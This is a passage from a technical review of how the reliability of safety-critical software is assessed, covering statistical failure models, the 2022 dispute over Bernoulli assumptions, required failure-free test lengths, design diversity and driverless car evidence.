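The best evidence for the aviation approach is its service record. Daniels and Tudor cite 27,012 commercial jets in service and nearly 30 years of experience with DO-178B and its successor, and write that in that time no passenger aircraft was lost because software developed to these standards failed to implement its requirements correctly. Software has also prevented accidents. Rushby credits warning systems that depend on software with largely eliminating crashes in which disoriented pilots flew a working aircraft into the ground. These crashes used to account for half of all aviation deaths.

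Writing before the 737 MAX crashes, Rushby could say that nobody had attributed any crash in passenger service to software error. Daniels and Tudor can still report no aircraft lost to software error because they count only failures to implement requirements. This record is good evidence that certified code meets its requirements, but much weaker evidence that the requirements are safe.

It is also a count of accidents over a period of service, the kind of evidence they distrust when someone offers it for a single program. They are not contradicting themselves, because they use it to defend an industry-wide way of working. But the count supports Littlewood and Strigini's reply that nobody can compare assurance practices without talking about frequencies.

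To work out what the record implies, Rushby starts from an inequality: the probability that software fails is at most the probability that it is imperfect multiplied by the probability that it fails if it is imperfect. Aircraft certification in effect sets the second factor to 1, so the upper limit on the probability of failure is the probability of imperfection. If the record supported a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, DO-178B would have to reduce the chance of imperfection to about one in a billion.

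Rushby doubts that it does. Software had contributed to several incidents on aircraft types with far less than a billion hours of operation, so he thinks the overall failure rate may be 10⁻⁷ per hour or worse. Manufacturers also test complete aircraft extensively, although they claim no credit for this under DO-178B. He finds it plausible that this testing brings the second factor below 10⁻³. The chance of imperfection would then be about 10⁻⁴. Rushby admits that he takes shortcuts, such as treating failures per hour as failures per demand, but the calculation still shows how much of a good record could come from something other than the standard.

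He lists other possible causes. Investigators study every accident and incident, and new designs change slowly. A few experienced companies do most of the work, and aircraft makers supervise their suppliers closely. Some of this was already changing in 2011, as manufacturers outsourced software to firms with no tradition of safety work and monitored them less. Researchers cannot easily separate the effects of these causes from those of the DO-178B objectives because the companies do not publish their internal data. Outsiders usually learn how a program went wrong only when a failure leads to an incident report.

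## Whether the failures of deterministic software can be treated as random

If a deterministic program fails on a given input from a given starting state, it will fail every time it runs under exactly those conditions. Both sides accept this but disagree about whether a probability can still describe when such a program will fail. Those who think it can rely on a model of the program's inputs.

### The input-space model

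*Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) sets out the model formally. Let D be the set of all inputs the program could receive, including bad data from faults elsewhere in the system. For each input d in D, Corr(d) is 1 if the program's output is correct and 0 otherwise. Only d affects this value, so the program always fails on the same inputs. The operational profile gives each input a probability, P(d). The program's probability of failure on demand (pfd) is the sum of P(d) over every input for which Corr(d) = 0.

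Suppose a program calculates how fast a pump should deliver a drug, and three faults make it fail on three separate groups of requests.

| Requests that the program gets wrong | Share at a hospital for adults | Share at a children's hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Patient weighs more than 200 kg | 1 in 5,000 | None |
| Patient weighs less than 2 kg | None | 1 in 50 |
| Dose is in an outdated unit | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
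| **Total (pfd)** | **0.00021** | **0.02001** |

The two hospitals run identical code, but it fails about 95 times as often at the children's hospital. If the supplier repaired the first fault, the pfd would fall by a factor of 21 at the adult hospital but would not noticeably change at the children's hospital.

Nothing about the program in this example is random. According to *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues, 1993), the uncertainty arises because people do not know which inputs will arrive or which untried inputs the program would get wrong. The pfd describes the uncertainty about which inputs will arrive, and the assessor's confidence describes the uncertainty about the program. An engineer who had found all three faults still could not tell whether the next patient will weigh more than 200 kg, and a manager with a full list of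 next year's patients could not tell which requests will fail. Only someone who knew both the faults and the patients could predict every failure, and that person would not need a probability.

Whether a probability suits a deterministic mechanism depends on how the conditions vary from one trial to the next. Coin tosses, like software, follow deterministic laws. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, remarks that if every toss had the same speed and spin, this uniformity might affect the results.

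### Bernoulli and Poisson processes

A Bernoulli process is a series of trials that each end in success or failure. The chance of failure, p, is the same in every trial, and no outcome affects another. The chance that the first failure comes on trial k is (1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹ × p, and on average it comes on trial 1/p. This model suits systems that respond to separate demands.

The equivalent for systems that run continuously is a Poisson process, in which failures occur at a constant rate λ and those in one period do not affect those in any other. The two models are closely related because control software reads its sensors at short intervals. If it takes 100 readings a second and fails on one reading in 10¹⁰, its failure rate is 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour.

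Both processes are memoryless. If the mean time to failure is 1,000 hours, then after a day without failure it is still 1,000 hours. An assessor who does not know the true failure rate can still grow more confident during that day, because each hour without failure is evidence that the rate is low.

Ladkin and Littlewood list the conditions that an assessor must establish before using either model:

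- The output depends only on the input, and nothing left over from earlier runs affects it.
- Outcomes are independent, and the chance of failure stays constant.
- Future inputs have the same distribution as past ones.
- Somebody detects every failure, including any that another failure hides.

Nearly all real software stores something, so the first condition seems to exclude it. Ladkin and Littlewood address this by redefining what counts as one input. For example, a controller that checks whether a temperature is rising too fast has to remember earlier readings. If it resets itself after each cycle, an assessor can treat all the readings between two resets as a single input, and the controller carries no memory from one such input to the next.

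This works less well for software that seldom resets. Ladkin and Littlewood imagine a client who has logged about 10⁸ failure-free hours on an operating system. A single input here is the whole sequence the system receives between start-up and shutdown, and no such sequence is likely to occur twice. They cannot see how the client could show that future sequences will follow the same distribution as past ones. Even a restart may not fully reset the system. They report that the Linux kernel leaves part of its memory uncleared to help it generate random numbers.

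They also insist that the future distribution must be identical to the past one, because some software has a maintenance mode in which it stops doing its normal job. If the inputs that trigger this mode never occurred in past use but sometimes occur in a new application, the software will fail there. If the two distributions differ on a share δ of demands, the pfd can rise by at most δ. But for a target of 10⁻⁴, a difference on one demand in 1,000 could mean missing the target by a factor of ten.

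### The exchange of 2022

The *Safety-Critical Systems eJournal* published a dispute about these conditions in 2022. Daniels and Tudor began it in the journal's first issue. They accept that each run of a program either succeeds or fails, but deny that the chance of success is usually the same every time. In May, Littlewood and Strigini (2022) replied in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor* that the pair had confused three questions: whether people misuse a model, whether the model fits the system, and whether there is enough evidence. Ladkin's article in July answered Daniels and Tudor's examples one by one.

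Daniels and Tudor imagine a program that adds one to a 16-bit counter on each run. The first 65,535 runs succeed, but on the next the counter wraps around to zero and the output is wrong. Ladkin uses almost the same example, with a counter that overflows after 255, to show what is not a Bernoulli trial. A trial needs a defined starting state, and he objects that Daniels and Tudor never define one. The counter cannot build up if the program clears its memory before each run. Otherwise, the runs depend on one another and the Bernoulli model does not apply. Littlewood and Strigini add that they explained in a public report in 1997 how to deal with stored state.

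Ladkin is right about the model, but his answer helps only an assessor who knows about the counter. An assessor who saw only 65,535 correct outputs might calculate 99.86 per cent confidence that the pfd is below 10⁻⁴. If the program recovers after each overflow, it fails only once in 65,536 runs, so the long-run failure frequency is indeed below 10⁻⁴. But the assessor would be wrong to think that the next run is as safe as any other. That mistake could be serious if many copies started together, because they would all fail on the same run.

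A program that mishandles leap days starts running on 1 March 2016. By the end of 28 February 2020, it has run for 35,040 hours without failure, and it fails the next day. Daniels and Tudor think those hours would have produced a high degree of confidence. Ladkin replies that the record justifies no such confidence, because the date is an input and all future dates lie outside the observed profile. Littlewood and Strigini call the failure to sample all the dates on which the system will run "a textbook mistake". A tester who set the clock to 10,000 dates drawn at random from the planned years of service would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of missing 29 February.

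The reply works if the tester knows the program uses the date. Ladkin admits unrecognised inputs are a practical problem, and describes a ship whose radar stopped working when experimenters jammed GPS signals in the North Sea. The manufacturer had said the radar did not use GPS, but one small component relied on it for timing. This is the most damaging of the examples, because a tester cannot sample an input that nobody knows about.

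Daniels and Tudor cite a study of a numerical library in which about 80 per cent of the components had no known defects, so the defects were concentrated in the rest. Ladkin does not see what this has to do with Bernoulli processes. Bishop (2017) had already explained why it is irrelevant in a mailing-list message, *A Critical-System Assurance Manifesto*. The Bernoulli model concerns the chance of hitting any defective region of the input space, however many faults that region combines. The example therefore fails as an objection to the probability of failure on demand (pfd). It matters more for predicting how many defects remain after finding one.

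Excel 97 contained a flight simulator that a user could start with an obscure series of keystrokes. Daniels and Tudor point out that software can work for years until someone triggers such a hidden feature. Ladkin treats the keystrokes as just another input, which the usual models include if it occurs at random. He concedes that the keystrokes cause difficulties if they are not random, as when an attacker planted the feature.

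A million copies of a program running for an hour each provide as many hours of operation as one copy running for a million hours. Daniels and Tudor deny that the two are equivalent, because the short runs give no confidence that the software will last even two hours. Ladkin restates the comparison as a million trials on one copy versus one trial on each of a million copies, and considers these the same or very nearly so. This is correct if the program resets between trials, but Daniels and Tudor were discussing continuous operation. A million one-hour runs would never reveal that a program slowly uses up memory and crashes after three hours. For software that runs over time, Ladkin suggests a Poisson process or another model in which the system starts afresh after certain events. But a Poisson process also treats every hour as interchangeable, so it would give the same false reassurance.

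Parallel runs can also miss faults that depend on rare external conditions. A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Paper on Software Reliability and the Urn Model* (2015) imagined a fault that appears only in atmospheric conditions that occur once a century. Ten years of testing would probably miss it, even with millions of hours accumulated across many machines, because all the machines would share the same ten years of weather.

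The two sides disagree less about particular systems than about the general conclusion. Daniels and Tudor call modelling software failures as a Bernoulli process "fundamentally flawed", yet accept that it might suit a safety interlock that stores no state. Littlewood and Strigini accept that the model often does not fit, but defend it for reactor protection, where demands may be a year apart and the probability of failure on demand should stay roughly constant for some time. Ladkin describes a simplified shutdown device that has one input line and clears all its memory after every command. Even there, the model covers only missed shutdowns, because unnecessary ones can happen at any moment and so need a continuous-time model.

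The examples show that an assessor has to establish the conditions for each system, but not that the conditions never hold. They still support much of Daniels and Tudor's warning about service history, because a long record of use does not reveal whether a program stores state or has an unrecognised input. Ladkin agrees that nobody should simply look up the required number of failure-free hours in IEC 61508 and apply it, and says that safety consultants often meet clients who want to do this.

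He also thinks refusing to use statistics has a drawback. A colleague's company makes industrial sensors whose software has not caused a failure in decades. Because the software is older than IEC 61508, the company would nominally have to rewrite it before using the sensors in a new safety-critical application. This would replace software that has a long, good record with software that has almost none. This is a strong case for using the record, provided the new application uses the sensors in the same way.

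### When tests depend on one another

Failures that cluster in time undermine the model, even though defects that cluster in the code do not. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) collects several reasons to expect such clusters of failures. Successive inputs are often similar, so a system that enters a region of inputs on which it fails may stay there for a while. A first failure may corrupt the stored state and make the next more likely. Conditions may also become steadily harder, as when an aircraft flies into a storm.

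In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022), they use a model with two parameters: x, the pfd, and λ, the chance that a failure follows a failure. (This λ is a probability and not the failure rate of a Poisson process.) The tests are independent if λ = x. If λ is larger, failures come in runs with an average length of 1/(1 − λ). The chance of passing n tests in a row is

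(1 − x) × [1 − (1 − λ)x/(1 − x)]ⁿ⁻¹.

For a system with a pfd of 10⁻³, the chance of passing 10,000 tests in a row depends heavily on λ:

| λ | Average run of failures | Chance of passing all 10,000 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 (independent) | About 1 | 0.005% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.7% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 37% |
| 1 | Endless | 99.9% |

If failures come in runs of ten, the runs must be about ten times rarer than isolated failures would be to give the same probability of failure on demand (pfd), and a tester can easily miss them all.

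An assessor seldom knows λ, so Salako and Zhao let her state how much she doubts that successive tests are independent, and then calculate the lowest confidence in the system consistent with her beliefs. In their examples, she gives a 5 per cent probability to positive correlation between successive tests and another 5 per cent to negative correlation. As the system passes more tests, this lowest confidence rises, peaks, and then falls towards zero. If she had assumed independence, it would have risen towards certainty.

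A simplified version shows why. Suppose the assessor wants a pfd below 10⁻⁴ and considers three possibilities:

- With probability 75 per cent, the pfd is 10⁻⁵ and the tests are independent.
- With probability 20 per cent, the pfd is 10⁻³ and the tests are independent.
- With probability 5 per cent, the pfd is 10⁻³ and λ = 1, so a system that passes the first test passes them all.

Her confidence in the target starts at 75 per cent. After 10,000 passes it rises to 93 per cent, because an independent system with a pfd of 10⁻³ would almost certainly have failed by then. After 100,000 passes it falls to 85 per cent, and after a million it is below 0.1 per cent. Even a good system, with a pfd of 10⁻⁵, should have failed about ten times in a million tests, so the perfect record is much easier to explain if the tests could not reveal failures.

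Confidence falls towards zero only in the worst case, and only if the assessor gives no probability to the system having no faults. If she moved 10 of her 75 percentage points to a pfd of exactly zero, her confidence after a million passes would be about 67 per cent. Salako and Zhao report preliminary results consistent with this. They suggest that an unreliable system might pass every test simply because the tests are too easy or the checker misses failures. An assessor who suspects either would learn more from examining the tests than from running another million.

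Their follow-up paper allows for failures during testing. In some scenarios, an assessor who has seen a few failures can justify more confidence than one who has seen none, presumably because isolated failures are evidence against the idea that every test passes regardless. Because the model keeps λ constant, it cannot represent stress that returns every winter or a software update that adds or removes faults.

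### When an attacker chooses the inputs

A pfd measured in ordinary use is a poor guide to security, because an attacker who discovers that an input breaks the system may send it next, even if it occurs only once in a trillion ordinary requests. Littlewood and colleagues argue that security never has a fixed operational profile, because attackers abandon methods that have failed and invent new ones. They still wanted a measure of security in operation. The existing American scheme, the Orange Book, graded systems mainly by their built-in safeguards, and nobody could infer from a grade how well a system would resist attack.

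One proposal is to measure security by the attacker's effort instead of by time. A system that nobody attacks can run forever without an intentional breach, and a bribe may succeed in an instant, so operating time is a poor measure of security. If E is the effort needed for the next breach, the security function R(e) = P(E > e) is the chance that the system withstands an attack of effort e. With effort measured in working days, R(100) = 0.9 would mean a 90 per cent chance of withstanding an attack that took 100 days' work. To work out the chance of a breach within a year, an owner would also need to know how much effort attackers will put in that year.

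Effort is hard to measure because it has to combine money, time, skill and experience, including what attackers learn by practising on other systems. The shape of R is also uncertain. In a memoryless process, each further day of effort would have the same chance of success. But attackers probably try their most promising ideas first, which lowers the chance as they go on, while learning about the system raises it. Littlewood and colleagues think these two effects might roughly cancel out, but they had no data. The chance clearly rises when an attacker guesses passwords. With 10,000 possible passwords and no repeated guesses, the first guess succeeds with probability one in 10,000. After 9,000 failures, the next succeeds with probability one in 1,000. The attacker may also gain something of value without a breach, because she could sell her list of failed guesses.

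With several attackers, the simplest formula is R = e^(−λS), where λ is now a breach rate per unit of effort and S is the attackers' total effort. It treats a thousand people who each try for a day as equivalent to one person who tries for a thousand days, and Littlewood and colleagues doubt that this is reasonable. R may also never reach zero, since some systems might withstand unlimited effort. After a first breach, the same weakness may allow many more with little effort, so breaches would come in clusters.

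Of the two uncertainties in the input-space model, the attacker now faces only one, because she knows what she will try next but not whether it will work. An owner who knew every weakness would still not know what she will try. The attacker and the owner can reasonably give different probabilities to the same breach, which is one reason Littlewood and colleagues treat these probabilities as degrees of belief. They suggested experiments in which "tame" attackers try to break into a real system while researchers record the attackers' effort and rewards. They wanted to begin with systems that needed only modest security, because only those would suffer enough breaches to study. Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues (1995) describe two such experiments in *Towards operational measures of computer security*.

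## How much reliability can be shown by testing and use

The most direct evidence that a system is reliable is a long run without a failure. If each demand is an independent trial with the same chance of failure, a short calculation gives how many demands without a failure are needed to support a given reliability claim.

### The length of a failure-free test

Suppose a buyer wants a probability of failure on demand (pfd) below p. A system whose pfd is exactly p gets through n demands without failing with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. A buyer who can tolerate a chance α of passing a system that bad sets e^(−np) equal to α and solves for n:

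n = ln(1/α)/p

The confidence level is 1 − α. For 95 per cent confidence, ln(1/α) is about 3.0, and for 99 per cent it is about 4.6. The same formula gives a number of hours when p is a failure rate per hour.

| Claim | Failure-free test for 95% confidence | Failure-free test for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| pfd below 10⁻³ | 2,996 demands | 4,605 demands |
| pfd below 10⁻⁴ | 29,957 demands | 46,052 demands |
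| Failure rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour | 3.0 billion hours | 4.6 billion hours |

(The Bayesian figures given earlier, 4,602 and 29,955, differ slightly because they come from a different starting point and an exact formula.)

A test of 46,000 demands is feasible for a protection system, because engineers can simulate each demand. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) mentions a test of this kind on the primary channel at Sizewell B. A test of 4.6 billion hours would take one copy of the software about 525,000 years. The fleet of a thousand aircraft described earlier would fly only about 10⁸ hours in its 30-year working life, so 46 such fleets would have to fly that long without a failure.

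If one failure occurs during the test, the tester needs about 66,400 demands in total, instead of 46,052, to have 99 per cent confidence in a pfd below 10⁻⁴. This applies only if nobody repairs the fault. Engineers usually repair it, which makes a new program, so the count of failure-free demands starts again at zero.

Annex D of IEC 61508 part 7 tabulates test lengths for engineers who want to reuse existing software. The annex is labelled "informative", so it is guidance and not a requirement (IEC, 2010). The standard sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs), each covering a tenfold band of failure rates. The table below compares the formula with Annex D, as Daniels and Tudor reproduce it, for continuously running systems at 99 per cent confidence.

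| Level | Band of dangerous failures per hour | Formula, at the strict end of the band | Annex D as reproduced | Formula, at the lenient end of the band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 4.6 × 10⁹ hours | 4.6 × 10⁹ hours | 4.6 × 10⁸ hours |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 4.6 × 10⁸ hours | 4.6 × 10⁸ hours | 4.6 × 10⁷ hours |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 4.6 × 10⁷ hours | 4.6 × 10⁷ hours | 4.6 × 10⁶ hours |
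| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 4.6 × 10⁶ hours | 4.6 × 10⁵ hours | 4.6 × 10⁵ hours |

The SIL 1 entry looks like a misprint. It breaks the pattern of the column, and the neighbouring entry for 95 per cent confidence is 3 × 10⁶ hours, so a tester would apparently need less evidence for more confidence.

Ladkin and Littlewood calculate their own tables at the lenient end of each band, so each test is one-tenth as long as in Annex D. Their choice seems better for showing that software belongs in a band, because a system belongs in SIL 3 or better once its failure rate is below 10⁻⁷. A test long enough to show a rate below 10⁻⁸ would qualify it for SIL 4.

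### Even odds of another run as long

Nearly 500,000 failure-free hours of testing give 99 per cent confidence that the software's mean time to failure is at least 100,000 hours. *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture* instead describes this result as giving 99 per cent confidence that the software will run for 100,000 hours without a failure. The two claims differ because a system with a mean time to failure of exactly 100,000 hours has only a 37 per cent chance of running that long without failing.

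Littlewood and Strigini directly calculate the chance that a system will keep running without failure. Let λ be its unknown failure rate and t₀ the number of failure-free hours so far.

1. Before the test, treat all values of λ as equally likely.
2. A system with failure rate λ survives t₀ hours with probability e^(−λt₀). After the test, Bayes' theorem therefore gives λ the probability density t₀e^(−λt₀).
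3. A system with failure rate λ survives a further t hours with probability e^(−λt). Averaging this over the density in step 2 gives t₀/(t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half. A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing, and it would need a billion failure-free hours to have an even chance of a billion more. After 460,000 failure-free hours, the chance of another 100,000 is 82 per cent.

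Littlewood and Strigini admit that their starting assumption is unrealistic, because an assessor nearly always knows something about how a system was built. So they also ask what she would have to believe before a test to conclude, after 1,000 failure-free hours, that the system has a 50 per cent chance of surviving a million hours. In one of their examples, she must already put that chance at 45.8 per cent, so she had nearly all of her final confidence before the test began.

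A good record from earlier projects cannot easily supply that much prior confidence. If a development method has produced a sufficiently reliable system in all n of its past uses, and the assessor began with no opinion about the method, her probability that it will succeed next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, the next system still has a one in 12 chance of falling short. Littlewood and Strigini think even this is optimistic, since it assumes that the projects are alike and that somebody has verified each success. They expect a good process record combined with a long test to increase confidence, but not dramatically.

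### What debugging adds

Testers who repair each fault as it appears can also use a reliability growth model, which fits a curve to the times between successive failures and extrapolates it to estimate the reliability of the latest version. An assessor can then use evidence from the whole period of debugging instead of only the time since the last repair.

Littlewood and Strigini applied one such model to a command and control system. The times below are in seconds of execution, according to Littlewood.

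| Failures so far | Total test time | Estimated mean time to next failure | Test time divided by mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 288.8 | 22 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 437.5 | 37 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776.3 | 54 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054.1 | 71 |

Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total test time grew nearly twelvefold, but mean time to failure grew less than fourfold. After almost 21 hours of execution, the program's expected time to its next failure was about 17 and a half minutes.

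Finding and fixing faults brings diminishing returns because some faults cause failures much more often than others. These faults tend to be found first. The remaining ones take longer to find, and removing each one improves reliability less.

In 1984, the IBM researcher E. N. Adams sorted the faults in nine large products into eight classes by how often each fault would cause a failure. In every product, about a third of the faults were in the rarest class, where each fault causes a failure about once in 5,000 years of execution. At most about 1 per cent were in the most frequent class, where each fault causes a failure about once in 19 months. A tester with one machine would practically never see a particular fault from the rarest class, but if 5,000 customers each ran a copy continuously, one of them would encounter it about once a year.

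A repair can also make a program less reliable, for example by removing a 5,000-year fault but introducing a 50-year one. Littlewood and Strigini cite evidence that some large systems eventually become so hard to repair safely that the next repair is as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it. Most growth models assume that repairs succeed, or average out the setbacks. For safety-critical software, Littlewood considers this a more serious objection than the slow rate of improvement, and it applies even to a modest target such as a pfd of 10⁻⁴. A cautious assessor therefore counts only the failure-free time since the last repair, and so again needs the test lengths in the first table.

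### The infeasibility argument

Butler and Finelli, of NASA's Langley Research Center, reached a similar conclusion in 1993. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, they accept that software "is either correct or incorrect with respect to its specification" and that its failures in use behave like a random process. But they argue that nobody can measure this process when the required failure rate is very low.

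Butler and Finelli consider a system that may fail with a probability of 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission, which implies a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours. If one copy is tested, the expected wait for the first failure is 1.14 million years. With 10,000 copies, it is still 114 years, and they say that fault-tolerant systems are usually too expensive to test more than ten copies.

Reliability growth models do not shorten the wait enough. Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment on six programs. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as the experimenters removed the first six bugs. A flight control system that reads ten inputs a second would need a probability of about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. If the early trend continued, the experimenters would have to remove 23 bugs to reach that level, and the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years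 to appear. Across the six programs, the estimated wait for the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. These figures rest on the generous assumption that a trend fitted to a handful of bugs would continue while the failure probability fell by about eleven more powers of ten.

Butler and Finelli work out an exception to this argument. Testing time depends on the number of inputs in a mission and how quickly a tester can run them. If a system receives only one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the 1.14 million years of testing fall to 1.32 years. They set such systems aside because few of them are real-time systems, and because slow systems usually need more time to process each input. The same effect shortens testing for a reactor protection system, which may wait a year for a demand.

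Faster computers have since made long simulated tests easier to run. Littlewood and Strigini accepted in 2011 that this had raised the level of reliability that testing can show, but pointed out that other doubts then become more important, such as whether the test equipment simulates demands properly and whether the program that checks the results does so correctly.

### Several versions of the same program

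Some engineers have hoped that majority voting, which protects hardware against broken parts, would also protect software against design faults. In N-version programming, a form of design diversity, separate teams write versions of a program from the same specification, the versions run together, and a voter takes the majority result.

If the versions fail independently, voting makes failure much less likely. Suppose each of three versions fails on one execution in a million (p = 10⁻⁶). The voter gives a wrong result only if at least two fail together, which happens with probability 3p² − 2p³, or about 3 × 10⁻¹². Butler and Finelli calculate that at one execution a second, the system would fail with a probability of about 10⁻⁸ in an hour. Testers could check each version's failure rate in a few million executions instead of testing the whole system for thousands of years.

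But if the three versions fail on exactly the same inputs, voting does not reduce the probability of failure. The probability of failure in an hour is then about 0.0036, more than 300,000 times higher.

In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. Participants wrote 27 versions from the same requirements, and the experimenters ran all of them on a million inputs. On average, a version failed on about 0.07 per cent of the inputs. If every version had failed independently at that rate, two or more would have failed together on only about 170 inputs. There were far more coincident failures than this, and Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99 per cent confidence level. Butler and Finelli report that other experiments confirmed the result.

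One reason is that different people make similar mistakes. Another is that some inputs are harder to handle than others, which matters even if the teams share no mistakes and never communicate. Suppose that 1 per cent of inputs are hard, that each team's program has a 10 per cent chance of failing on any hard input, and that no program fails on the rest. Each program then fails on one input in 1,000. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on one input in a million. But on a hard input, both fail with probability 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01. Since 1 per cent of inputs are hard, the two fail together on one input in 10,000, which is a hundred times as often.

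Let θ be the chance that a newly written version fails on a given input. The probability that two versions fail together on a random input is the average of θ², which equals the square of the average of θ plus the variance of θ. Two versions therefore fail independently only if every input is equally hard. Their failures are less correlated if the two teams find different inputs hard, which is a reason to have the teams use different methods.

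Diversity still improves reliability, but by much less than it would if versions failed independently. Daniels and Tudor cite an analysis by Les Hatton, who used the Knight and Leveson data and found that voting among three versions reduced failures by a factor of five to nine on average. If the versions had failed independently at the average rate, the factor would have been nearly 500, so multiplying the failure rates together would have greatly overestimated the benefit. The European aviation regulator, EASA, promotes dissimilar software for flight controls without mandating it, while the FAA takes a different view.

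Butler and Finelli think that even a better experiment could not show that the versions of a particular system are independent enough. Suppose that each version fails once in 100,000 hours and that two versions fail together once in ten million hours. In a test of 100 years, the experimenters would most likely see no coincident failures. They might then assume independence and calculate a failure rate of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which is more than 300 times too low. An experiment can expose strong dependence between unreliable programs, as Knight and Leveson's did, but ruling out weak dependence between very reliable ones would take as long as testing the whole system directly.

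### A simple second channel

A "possibly perfect" second channel, like the one at Sizewell B, needs a weaker kind of independence. Littlewood and Rushby multiply the probability that the complex channel fails by the probability that the simple one is imperfect, rather than multiplying two failure rates.

The simple channel's imperfection does not depend on the demand, so a hard demand cannot make both the complex channel's failure and the simple channel's imperfection more likely. The calculation uses the cautious assumption that if the simple channel is imperfect, it always fails when the complex one does. With a probability of failure on demand of 10⁻³ for the complex channel and a probability of imperfection of 10⁻³ for the simple one, the product is 10⁻⁶.

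The assessor's beliefs about the two channels may still depend on each other, because both teams could have misunderstood the same requirement. *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture* deals with this by adding a probability C that a common cause defeats both channels. If C is 10⁻⁵, a limit that the British nuclear industry sets on such claims, the total probability that both fail is 10⁻⁵ + (1 − 10⁻⁵) × 10⁻⁶, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. This is much better than testing alone could easily support, but over 90 per cent of it comes from C, so improving either channel would hardly change it. The argument also works only for systems that a simple device can put into a safe state, such as a reactor that can shut down, so it does not apply to an aircraft in flight.

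### Driverless cars

Cars are an interesting case because human drivers provide a standard to compare them with. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, whose 2016 study Daniels and Tudor cite, started from an American rate of about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The test-length formula then gives the distance that driverless cars would have to cover without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that their rate is no higher:

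ln(20)/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12 and a half years to cover the required distance of about 275 million miles, and they would have to use the same software throughout. A single death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles.

Fewer miles than this still provide some evidence. After 100 million miles without a death, we can be 66 per cent confident that the fleet's death rate is below that of human drivers, and after 200 million miles we can be 89 per cent confident.

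Showing that the cars are moderately safer than human drivers takes far longer. Suppose their death rate is 20 per cent lower than the human rate. Over a distance in which human drivers would cause h deaths, the fleet would cause about 0.8h, with a standard deviation of √(0.8h). For 95 per cent confidence, the gap of 0.2h must be at least 1.645 standard deviations, so h must be about 54. Human drivers would cause that many deaths in five billion miles, over which the fleet would cause about 43.

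Less serious crashes are much more common, so it takes much less driving to support claims about them. For a type of crash that human drivers have once in a million miles, three million miles without one would show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is no higher than the human one. Showing a 20 per cent improvement would take about 54 million miles. Tens of millions of miles can therefore provide strong evidence about common crashes but very little about deaths.

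Inferring a lower death rate from a lower injury rate requires assuming that the two fall together. This is plausible if the software mainly prevents ordinary lapses of attention, but less so if it has rare faults of its own that cause unusually severe crashes. The human average also includes motorways, storms and country roads at night, so a fleet that operates only in a few cities should be compared with human drivers on the same streets.

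### Building confidence from limited exposure

Developers often start with a small fleet in easy conditions and expand if nothing goes wrong. Peter Bishop, Andrey Povyakalo and Lorenzo Strigini have modelled this practice mathematically, calling it "bootstrapping" confidence. In a simple version, an assessor assigns a probability θ to the system having no fault that could cause the accident in question, and assumes nothing about how bad the system is if it does have such a fault.

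Let x be the chance that a faulty system would survive the first t₀ hours. Given that the system has survived them, the probability that it survives another t₀ hours is

[θ + (1 − θ)x²]/[θ + (1 − θ)x].

If x is close to 0, a faulty system would almost certainly have failed already, so a system that has survived is probably free of faults. If x is close to 1, even a faulty system will probably survive the next period. The chance of surviving the next period is lowest for a value of x in between, and that lowest chance is a minimum that holds whatever the true failure rate is.

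| Prior probability of no such fault | Minimum chance of surviving another t₀ | Minimum chance of surviving another tenth of t₀ |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82.8% | 97.4% |
| 90% | 97.4% | 99.6% |
| 99% | 99.7% | 99.96% |

Littlewood and Strigini's assessor, who initially treated all failure rates as equally likely, gave the system only even odds of running for another t₀ without failure. Most of the difference arises because she gave no probability to a failure rate of exactly zero. Expanding use gradually helps because each extension is short compared with the experience already accumulated, as the last column shows.

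The method depends on θ, the probability that the program has no faults, and early operation cannot provide this value. Evidence of careful development can help because, as Littlewood and Strigini argued in 2011, good practice is evidence that a program has no faults, not that its failure rate is below a particular figure. No one could plausibly claim that a driverless car will never cause an accident, but the same reasoning works approximately if θ is instead the probability that the car's accident rate is negligible over the period in question. New conditions weaken the argument, so confidence gained from operating a fleet in dry cities does not fully carry over to snowy ones.

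Even so, the guarantee covers only the near future. A 99.6 per cent chance of no fatal accident in the next few months may justify a small expansion, but it is far from showing a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour.

### When nobody can demonstrate the requirement

A system may be far more reliable than anyone can show in advance. The Bell telephone switches in the United States reportedly stayed within their limit of three minutes' outage a year until a large failure in January 1990. Littlewood also cites the good safety records of recent airliners. But these records were available only after years of use by many customers. He also mentions the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket, whose engineers were no less competent.

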